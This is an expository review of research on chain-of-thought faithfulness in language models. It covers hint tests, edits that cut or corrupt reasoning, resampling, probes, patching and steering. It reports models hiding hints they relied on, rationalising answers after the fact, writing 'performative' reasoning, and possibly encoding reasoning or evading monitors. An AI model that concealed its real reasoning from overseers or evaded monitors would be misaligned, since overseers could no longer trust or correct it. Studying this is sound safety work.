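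In April 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned them 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers does not explain the omissions.

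Chen and colleagues expected that training on hard mathematics and coding problems would make Claude rely more on its written reasoning and therefore mention hints more often. The rate of mentions rose at first, by 63% and 41% in relative terms on two sets of questions, but levelled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, the written reasoning leads towards the right answer and then abruptly switches to the hinted one.

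Anthropic concludes that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". There is good evidence that the models leave out some of their reasoning, but "hide" suggests that they do so on purpose, which an omission cannot establish.

When the written reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the reader loses that information, but this isn't evidence that the model does, because the hint is still in the prompt and available to every later forward pass. Even a faithfulness rate of zero would therefore not show whether the text gives the model what it needs to continue.

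Anthropic acknowledges that planted hints are contrived. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. A bias towards "yes" would explain both answers, but a reader could not tell that from either argument. These questions are more natural than hinted ones, but the experimenters have to infer the hidden cause from a pattern across many answers.

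### Why the same model gets different rates

Young ran the hint test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five kinds of hint that consist of added text moved the answer to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation; two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

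DeepSeek-R1, one of the twelve models, acknowledged hints at almost double the rate Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young also got different rates from the same R1 outputs by counting acknowledgements in other ways.

| Method | Rate for DeepSeek-R1 |
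|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' hints and judge | 39% |
| Young's hints, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young's hints, with a keyword search and then three model judges for unmatched texts | 94.8% |
| Young's hints, with a keyword search of the final answer only | 72.5% |

The third method, a keyword search, counts a text as faithful if it contains a phrase like "the professor believes". The Sonnet judge instead decides whether the reasoning depends on the hint. If a model restates the question, including the professor's opinion, and then argues for C entirely from chemistry, its text passes the keyword search but may fail with the judge. For hints about a professor, the keyword search rates 97.3% of texts as faithful and the judge 53.9%. A companion study by Young (2026) compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 texts. On the professor hints, agreement between classifiers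 was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The ranking of models in *Lie to Me* changes considerably between the two main methods, although the paper describes it as stable. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh with the Sonnet judge and first with the keyword method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. The ranking of hints changes too. With the Sonnet judge, models acknowledge social pressure least often. They acknowledge a hint about their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a stolen answer key. Young suggests that admitting deference may conflict with how developers train models to reason independently. But with the keyword method, models acknowledge the professor hint most often, so it is too early to accept this kind of explanation.

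The result also depends on which text the judge reads. In a keyword count across all twelve models, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression. A simpler explanation is that the models were told to select one answer but not asked what had influenced their choice.

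In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that an omission does not always make a chain of thought unfaithful. A written account of a model's computation has to leave most of it out, so an account that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. On multi-step reasoning questions, many of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger token budget.

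The distinction between false and incomplete is sound, but it doesn't help a reader who needs to know what decided the answer.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's written reasoning to test whether the model used it, which a hint test cannot show. They studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tests, where its chains of thought averaged four sentences.

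They first cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer with no text as with the full text, the text probably made no difference. They plotted the share of unchanged answers against the amount of text kept, and used the area above the curve as the score for each test. A score of 0 means cutting never changed an answer.

The experimenters also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to calculate what share of the whole population owns at least four. The model had correctly calculated 7.2%. The experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue from there. It arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The figure in the question was still 24%, so the model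 had followed its written reasoning over the question.

| Test | Score for cutting short | Score for inserting a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
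| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model needed little written reasoning, and the edits had little effect. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer, but accuracy rose by only about one point, so written reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. The text may have had no effect, or the model may be able to get the answer from either memory or the text, so that removing one leaves the other. After an inserted mistake, the model may also have corrected the error without writing the correction down. A changed answer is better evidence because it shows that the text had an effect, though not that the effect came from the text's ordinary meaning.

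When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not rise above its level without reasoning, and on two tests it fell slightly. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* that the earlier finding that dots can replace a chain of thought involved models trained to use them. An ordinary assistant had not learned to do so.

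For the last edit, a language model reworded the beginning of the reasoning and the assistant continued from the new version. Accuracy stayed about the same. If the assistant had stored information in its choice of words, like the function that adds 10 to every Catalan number, rewording should have destroyed it. So this assistant probably wasn't using such a code on these tests.

The test works only if the paraphrase keeps the meaning. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), Resck, Sun and colleagues found that paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as deliberately inserted mistakes did, so they count paraphrasing as a way of corrupting the text.

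Lanham and colleagues also report that larger models are less faithful on most tasks. Their edits measure how much a model relies on its written reasoning. A model that can answer from memory will keep its answer when that reasoning is removed, even if the reasoning correctly stated the fact it remembered. Larger models remember more, so at least part of the decline in measured faithfulness may reflect ability rather than dishonesty.

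Resck and colleagues tested this idea by giving four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same exam questions in eight languages. They expected the models to recall less in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. They then replaced one word of the models' reasoning with its opposite. On questions that mainly require knowledge, this shifted the probability of 4% of the answers in English and 35% in Yoruba.

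They also compared the languages question by question, using questions that a model had validly answered in both. On knowledge questions, the edit changed the answer in Yoruba but not in English in 80 cases, and in English but not in Yoruba in 9. On questions that require working something out, the counts were 73 and 40. This is what one would expect if models rely on their text when they can't recall the answer.

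Other results fit less well. Within a single language, the answers a model was less confident about did not depend more on the text. Cutting the reasoning short did not clearly produce the pattern either. Only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were valid, against 97% in English, so the valid Yoruba outputs may be unusual.

### Telling apart the ways a text can fail

Liu and colleagues combine these edits to diagnose three faults. In post-hoc rationalisation, the model reaches its answer before writing the text or early in it, then writes an argument for that answer. In encoded reasoning, the model needs the text but reasons through it in a code that a monitor cannot read. In internalised reasoning, the model does the work in the forward passes that produce the text, while the words are unrelated to the problem.

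The table shows what they expect to happen to the probability of the original answer after each edit.

| Type of reasoning | Remove the text | Paraphrase it | Replace it with reasoning about another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Falls | Stays the same | Falls |
| Encoded | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Internalised | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Post-hoc | Stays the same | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

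To test the scheme, they trained copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, to have each fault. One copy learned to write using a fixed codebook, and another learned to write about a different puzzle before correctly answering the one it was given. For the post-hoc version, they put the answer in the prompt. They used three kinds of puzzle that another small model solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it.

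Each edit revealed the fault it was designed to detect, but the signal from paraphrasing was clearest early in training and tended to fade later. The encoded and internalised versions also did not always stay accurate, which may have distorted some of the scores.

The score for removing the text is

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\log p - \log p_0}{-(\log p + \log p_0)}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the answer with the text and $p_0$ the probability without it. If removing the text lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91. But a fall from 0.99 to 0.9 still scores 0.83, although the model would nearly always give the same answer without the text. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that the model needed its reasoning. Liu and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing each altered model with the original.

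The post-hoc case was also easy to detect. The prompt contained the answer both with and without the reasoning, so removing the reasoning could hardly affect the model's answer. Post-hoc reasoning would be harder to detect in a model that leans towards an answer the prompt doesn't contain.

Unlike the hint test, these edits provide some evidence about what the text contributes to the model's answer. If removing the text makes the answer much less likely, the text supplied a result that the model could not readily produce without it. The edits cannot show whether the model also computed something it did not write down.

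### Resampling from a chosen sentence

An inserted mistake is usually a sentence that the model would not have written itself, and its reaction may be untypical. Resampling uses only the model's own sentences. The experimenter keeps the reasoning up to some point, lets the model finish it many times, and counts how often it reaches the original answer. The experimenter then repeats this with one more step included. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call the difference the step's advantage:

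$$A(s, a) = P(\text{original answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{original answer} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the question with the reasoning so far, and $a$ is the next step. Du and colleagues used 50 continuations per step, mostly with small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changes the probability by more than ten percentage points.

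In one geometry problem, the model twice suspected an error. The first time, it wondered whether it had misread the problem, and the probability of its final answer didn't change. The second time, it questioned the coordinates of point A and found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Both sentences begin with "Alternatively" and look equally important.

Such steps are rare. In one set of responses from the smallest model, only 1.8% of the steps were consequential. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text alone, and scored how well each model ranked them above the rest. Guessing would score about 0.02, and an ideal judge would score only about 0.5 to 0.6 because the measurements of importance are noisy.

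The best judge without special training reached about a ninth of that ceiling on familiar kinds of problem. On the same problems, judges trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 when the response ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 when it ended in a right one. Wrong answers may be easier because the model often invents them in the last step, which is an easy place for a judge to guess. When the answer was right, these judges could tell little from a legible text about which steps had mattered.

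A step with zero advantage can still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression piece by piece. If the model was already going to write the next piece correctly, writing it doesn't change the odds of a correct answer, but the model might fail if it couldn't work out that piece at all.

With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. The model was free to reason at length in every continuation, so this figure shows that it reliably gets to the answer, but not whether it already had the answer at the start. This weakens Du and colleagues' inference that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". Testing that inference would require cutting the reasoning short.

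Other experiments try to measure more directly whether a sentence is necessary. According to Du and colleagues, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues do this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) by comparing a sentence with continuations in which the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point. The results are unstable when the model nearly always writes the same thing, because there are few alternatives to compare. A model may also repeat the idea of a removed sentence a little later, so in *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues keep resampling until the idea stays out. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) returns to corrupting single steps to find where in a chain they influence the answer most.

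Resampling also helps explain what happens in a hint test. When a chain of thought leaves out a hint, the model may have adopted the hinted answer at once and then made up a justification. Du and colleagues found some support for this with 100 stories about moral conflicts, in which the model had to say whether the story's author was in the wrong. Suggesting that the author was not in the wrong raised agreement with that view from 37% to 95%. The share of responses containing a consequential step was 58% without the suggestion and 15% with it.

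However, the suggestion was still in the prompt during every continuation, so it could have influenced each sentence along the way instead of settling the answer at the start. To separate these possibilities, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written under a hint and placed it after the same question without the hint. The model still leaned towards the hinted answer, and more strongly when more of the reasoning was included. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also argues that unfaithful chains are often not purely post-hoc. It suggests that models leave out the hint because sentences in a chain of thought usually serve a purpose, and mentioning the hint may not help the model.

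If so, the text carries the reasoning that leads to the answer. A reader can check the argument and may find its weak step, but cannot see what made the model argue that way. The chain would fail a hint test but could still pass a test of reliance, which is another reason the designs produce different results for the same model.

### Is the text faithful when the model needs it?

Anthropic's summary notes that the questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, which has become the main objection to hint tests. Using the hints didn't require one either. If the prompt gives the answer as C, the model can copy the C in a single forward pass, regardless of what it writes before answering. A model's failure to mention such a hint may therefore be weak evidence about tasks where it needs written reasoning to succeed.

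Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) developed this objection in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish text that rationalises an answer from text that does part of the computation. If a model cannot use a hint without writing several steps, a monitor should be able to see the model using it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took a similar view in August 2025. Liu and colleagues summarise METR's view as being that a chain of thought may be a reliable record only on tasks the model cannot do without one.

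In 2026, Dhoot repeated an experiment by Emmons and colleagues that compares questions with no hint, a simple hint, and a hint that the model has to decode. For example, a complex hint may number the letters from A = 0 and define the answer as (X + I + H) mod 4. The sum is 23 + 8 + 7 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. The Gemini models that Emmons and colleagues tested often followed simple hints without saying so. They chose the option that a complex hint pointed to hardly more often than they did with no hint, and when they did use the hint, they decoded it in their written reasoning.

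Dhoot found the same in eleven models from six families, using questions that each model could usually answer unaided. All eleven silently followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points.

This supports the objection, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models were unable to use a complex hint silently or just not inclined to. To investigate, Dhoot measured how well models could decode various hints when they had to answer immediately. Most needed to write out their work to multiply numbers of several digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not, so a task that requires written reasoning from one model may not require it from another.

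Models also often write out reasoning steps when they don't need to. Dhoot found that even when a model could decode a hint without writing, it mentioned the hint in more than 70% of cases. Dhoot suspects that this habit comes from training. If so, developers could destroy it by training models against monitors. A model might also need to write out its reasoning but do so in a coded form, which these experiments did not test for.

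The objection applies only when the influence itself is hard to use, however hard the overall task is. A long proof may require thousands of written steps, but a slight preference for one of two approaches fits into a single forward pass. Results from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic fit this reading. They found less faithfulness on harder questions, and training on hard problems raised it only to 28% and 20%, but the hints were no harder to use than before. A model has to write down intermediate results when a calculation is too deep for one forward pass, but it doesn't have to write down why it chose that calculation.

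## Experiments that read or alter the model's activations

Editing the text can show that a model relies on its written reasoning, but researchers have to examine the activations to find out what the model computed but didn't write down. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of the experiments use open models, many of them small.

### Probes, patches and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know in advance whether a model will answer yes or no. They run it on several hundred questions and record the vector at one token and one layer each time. They then average the vectors that preceded a "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

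$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The result is a direction $w$ in activation space. The more closely a new question's vector points along $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the answer, but the model may not use that information. Suppose a probe is tested on plausible and implausible sentences about sports players, and most of the implausible ones are about basketball. The activations will record which sport a sentence is about, so the probe could predict "implausible" from the sport alone, before the model has computed anything about the player.

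Researchers test whether the model uses a piece of information by changing its activations and observing the effect on the answer. Activation patching copies a vector from one run into another, then runs the rest of the network from that point. Steering adds a chosen direction, such as $w$, to the model's activations.

A single vector mixes many pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits it into features, only a few of which are active at once. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, write the two steps as

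$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, r + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat r = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $r$ is the model's vector, $a$ lists how strongly each feature is active, and $\hat r$ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild $r$ from the features. One autoencoder for the small model Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 features, with about 105 active at a time. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the names are informed guesses. They can then subtract a feature from the vector and measure the effect. (Other tools turn activations into whole sentences for a human reader.)

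### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace how features influence one another inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed "36+59=" with 95, without writing a chain of thought.

The trace showed two parallel pathways. In the approximate one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 fed into a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which dealt only with the last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into a feature for sums ending in 5. The two pathways together determine the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 within five of 92. The model never has to carry a one, since the approximate pathway already estimates the whole sum.

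When asked how it had got the answer, Claude said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as taught in schools. This method is correct, but it doesn't match the computation traced in the model. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to add by predicting the results of sums.

Claude wrote this description after its answer, so the description could not have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and later forward passes take it as input, so this example does not show that chains of thought are equally unreliable. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15", it could have used the 15 in the next step, although the text would still not have shown how the network got 15.

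Another example from Lindsey and colleagues does concern reasoning in text. A user asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said they had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. According to the trace, the model got the 0.8 by in effect dividing the user's answer by 5, so the written steps reverse the order of the computation.

These traces come from a substitute network that only approximates the original model, although experiments that suppressed features in the original supported the main steps. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

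### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a probe to look for a model's final answer in its activations just before it starts to reason. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four sets of yes-or-no questions. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activation vector at the colon.

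They scored the probes by AUC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers that changed when dots replaced the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 2% |
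| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% | 52% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% | 20% |

The probe did best on tasks where written reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. One would expect this if the model computes the answers to easy questions before it starts writing and the answers to harder ones as it writes.

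In the sports row, the probe could predict most final answers from the vector at the colon, but the model changed its answer about half the time when dots replaced the reasoning. The strange prompt may explain some of this, since the model did better when simply told to answer at once. The vector contained the information, but the model apparently still needed the text to use it, so a successful probe doesn't show that the text is unnecessary.

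To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$. Adding $w$ changed more answers than adding the random vectors for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

The written reasoning often changed along with the answer. For instance, one model had correctly judged a sports sentence implausible, but now wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stand, then rejected the statement saying so.

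Cox and colleagues argue that invented premises like the one about Messi show intact reasoning in support of a fixed answer, not a general breakdown. But in a sample of 200 steered responses, a language model acting as judge classified 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. So the steering often did damage the reasoning. It also acted on the answer tokens and may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no", as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. To rule this out, they would have to stop steering before the answer.

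An early answer can also change. When the experimenters replaced the reasoning with a subtly wrong version, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms, the task on which the early answer was easiest to read. The results may not carry over to models trained to reason. With GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the probes did well only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on every task.

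### Text that continues after the answer is fixed

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tracked the answer throughout the chain of thought. They used three methods at each point:

- A probe predicted the final answer from the activations so far.
- The experimenters cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option.
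- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged whether the model had settled on an answer.

A probe that read one token at a time did barely better than chance, because no single token in a long text reliably contains the answer. The probes that worked attended to all the tokens so far and learned which to weight most.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate near the start, while the monitor could identify the answer only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise as the text gets longer. This difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. Even on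 the hard questions, then, the probe could often read GPT-OSS's answer before the monitor could identify it from the text.

In one MMLU question, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe assigned the eventual answer a probability of more than 90% from the beginning. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. In another question, about printing part of a list in Python, the model initially favored an answer that fits an old version of the language. The model then wrote that the versions differ, and the probe's prediction switched at about the same point.

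Boppana and colleagues call text like that in the first case "performative". Readers of such text do lose something, because they can't tell from it how settled the answer is. But the word also suggests that the reasoning serves no purpose, which is harder to show. The Python question started similarly, with a favoured answer that rose to 90%, and there the checking was useful, so someone can tell that a check was unnecessary only after it has found nothing.

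The model's expressions of doubt still carried some information. Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking occurred in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. However, the experimenters found no consistent link between when the model wrote that it had changed its mind and when the probe's prediction shifted.

The model loses nothing by writing more than it needs. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident preserved 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence preserved the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens.

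A model forced to answer early may keep reasoning after the cut. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning short by inserting the marker that normally ends it. Two of their four models often continued reasoning in the space meant for the answer, then produced the marker again. This happened in 16% to 34% of cases on average for those two models, depending on the stopping method, and in less than 3% for the others. An experimenter who lets a model write freely after the cut may therefore credit it with an answer it did not have when it was cut off. Boppana and colleagues avoid most of this problem by reading the probabilities of the four answer options directly.

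### Does the answer depend on activations at the reasoning tokens?

The answer may be present early and still depend on the written reasoning. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, test this dependence with patching, one layer at a time. They run a model on a question with reasoning and on the same question without it. Then they replace the vectors at the reasoning tokens with vectors from the run without reasoning, and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen other tokens. For layer $\ell$, the CoT Mediation Index (CMI) is

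$$\text{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{CoT}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{CoT}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the fall after one kind of patch, or 0 if the log-probability rises. If patching the reasoning tokens lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Falls of 0.006 and 0.002 would also give 0.5, so the index shows how specific an effect is to the reasoning tokens, but says little about its size. The index is set to 0 when both falls are close to zero.

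Sathyanarayanan and colleagues applied it to eleven models, using 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts to answer. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Mean CMI over all layers | Average share of layers with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
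| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 1.9% |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0% |

In most models, only a few layers showed the effect. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far higher than phi-4, which is almost four times as large. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning explains the difference. They interpret scores near zero as a sign that models may bypass the written reasoning.

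The experiment is poorly suited to that conclusion because the models did not write the reasoning. The prompts contained facts and intermediate questions from the dataset, so a low score may only mean that a model could answer without them. Another test on common misconceptions also gave scores near zero, but its prompts contained no reasoning beyond the phrase "Let's think step by step".

The method can also miss real dependence. If information from the reasoning tokens has already reached later tokens at layer 5, patching the reasoning tokens at layer 20 has little effect, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out. The data may also contain a mistake, since two different models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical results in every column. The index is a reasonable idea, but it still needs to be tested on text the models wrote themselves.

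Wang and colleagues compare two ways of reaching an answer, directly and after a chain of thought. They use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that are active at the answer position in both cases. Then they remove those shared features from the direct run and measure

$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer without the shared features})$$

Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared features usually lowered the answer's probability considerably, while removing the same number of other active features hardly changed it. The effect was generally largest in the middle to late layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it varied by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

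The amount of overlap between the two runs predicted this effect poorly. Cases with above-average similarity were only 8% more likely than the baseline to have an above-average $\Delta p$. As with probes, finding a feature in both runs does not show that it matters in either. Some features that mattered corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues interpret a large $\Delta p$ as evidence of faithfulness, but a model that recalls the answer at once and then writes a justification could score just as well, because the features behind the recalled answer will probably be active at the end of both runs. The test also covers only questions on which the two runs gave the same answer, so it leaves out the cases where written reasoning changed the answer. It shows that the two runs share important features, but not that the text contributed to the answer.

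### Recovering arithmetic answers from single vectors

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested how much a single vector from a chain of thought can do by itself. A model first wrote out its solution to a problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave it the same problem, told it to write only the final answer, and replaced the vector at the last position of the prompt with the vector from one reasoning token at the same layer.

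| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems where at least one patch worked | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes nearly all the problems the models got wrong in writing. But a problem counts as recovered if any patch succeeds, and there were many attempts. Patching a chain of 150 tokens at 16 layers gives 2,400 attempts. Individual patches succeeded about 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the model and the layer's depth.

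After a successful patch, the model often ignored the instruction to give only the answer and wrote out new reasoning. In Llama, patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model wrote a full solution, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave a bare answer. Patches from verbs worked much better than those from the numbers in a calculation, and patches from early in the text worked better than later ones.

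One problem asks how long 720 grams of food will last three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. In its original reasoning, the model left out the number of cats and got 6 days. The experimenters then copied in the vector from the word "need", roughly the thirteenth token of that reasoning, and the model wrote a new calculation that gave the correct answer, 2 days. The vector may have contained little more than the start of a worked solution, which would have led the model to solve the problem in text again without the vector having to contain the answer.

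The control partly supports both readings. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the vectors in successful patches with random ones of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still produced the right answer. So the content of the vector matters, but disrupting the instruction is sometimes enough. A vector from the reasoning on a different problem would be a better control, because it would preserve the tendency to write out steps while removing everything specific to the original problem.

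The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence. The activations often contain something that helps the model find the solution, but that doesn't mean they contain the solution itself. If the model had already worked out the right answer and failed to use it, it would have lost something, but most of these successes could occur without that.

### When the measurement changes the mechanism

All of these interventions assume that the model otherwise works as usual. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger’s CoT* that this assumption can be false. They gave GPT-OSS 20B sums of two three-digit numbers and standardised its written steps. For 111 + 435, the steps are 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546.

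If Kang and colleagues change the 511 in the second step to 611, a model that relies on the written number should continue with 641. Across all the steps they tested, the model followed such changes only 39.3% of the time. When it only had to copy the final sum, it still gave the original number about half the time. They conclude that in those cases the model had determined the answer independently of the text. But the text still contained 541 + 5, so the model could have recalculated the sum from that.

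When allowed to continue freely after a change, the model usually pointed out the error and corrected it (73.3% of 60 hand-labelled responses). This raised the possibility that the model normally uses the written number but stops using it when it looks wrong.

They tested this on the second addition by controlling the model's attention. With attention free to adjust, the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time. When they forced it to use attention patterns recorded from unaltered sums, the rate rose to 73.3%. Patterns recorded from altered sums gave 14.7%, so freezing attention does not have this effect by itself. The model apparently draws on the written number in an ordinary run and turns away from it after an edit. (Freezing attention is an intervention too, so this is strong evidence about the ordinary run but not a direct view of it.)

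The objection is most serious for experiments that find no effect. A CMI near zero may mean that the rest of the network compensated for the patch. When Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the written reasoning, a model that kept its answer may still have relied on its unedited reasoning, so their scores could underestimate reliance. Cox and colleagues' failure to steer GPT-OSS 20B is also less informative, because Kang and colleagues found the same model adapting to an altered text.

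Interventions can also produce false positives. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a representation that normally plays no role activated a dormant pathway and altered the output. The successful steering by Cox and colleagues is open to this criticism because it shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that it does so without intervention. The patches of Mehrafarin and colleagues are even more open to it because they visibly switch the model from answering directly to writing out a solution.

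Wang and colleagues remove features that are already active, which is less likely to trigger an unused pathway, and their control makes general damage an unlikely explanation. If other features compensate for the missing ones, their figures are too low. The trace of 36 + 59 follows an unaltered run, so its main weakness remains the substitute network. Probes only read the activations, so the objection does not apply to them. The early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU are therefore among the more secure results, particularly since the forced answers match the probes' readings.

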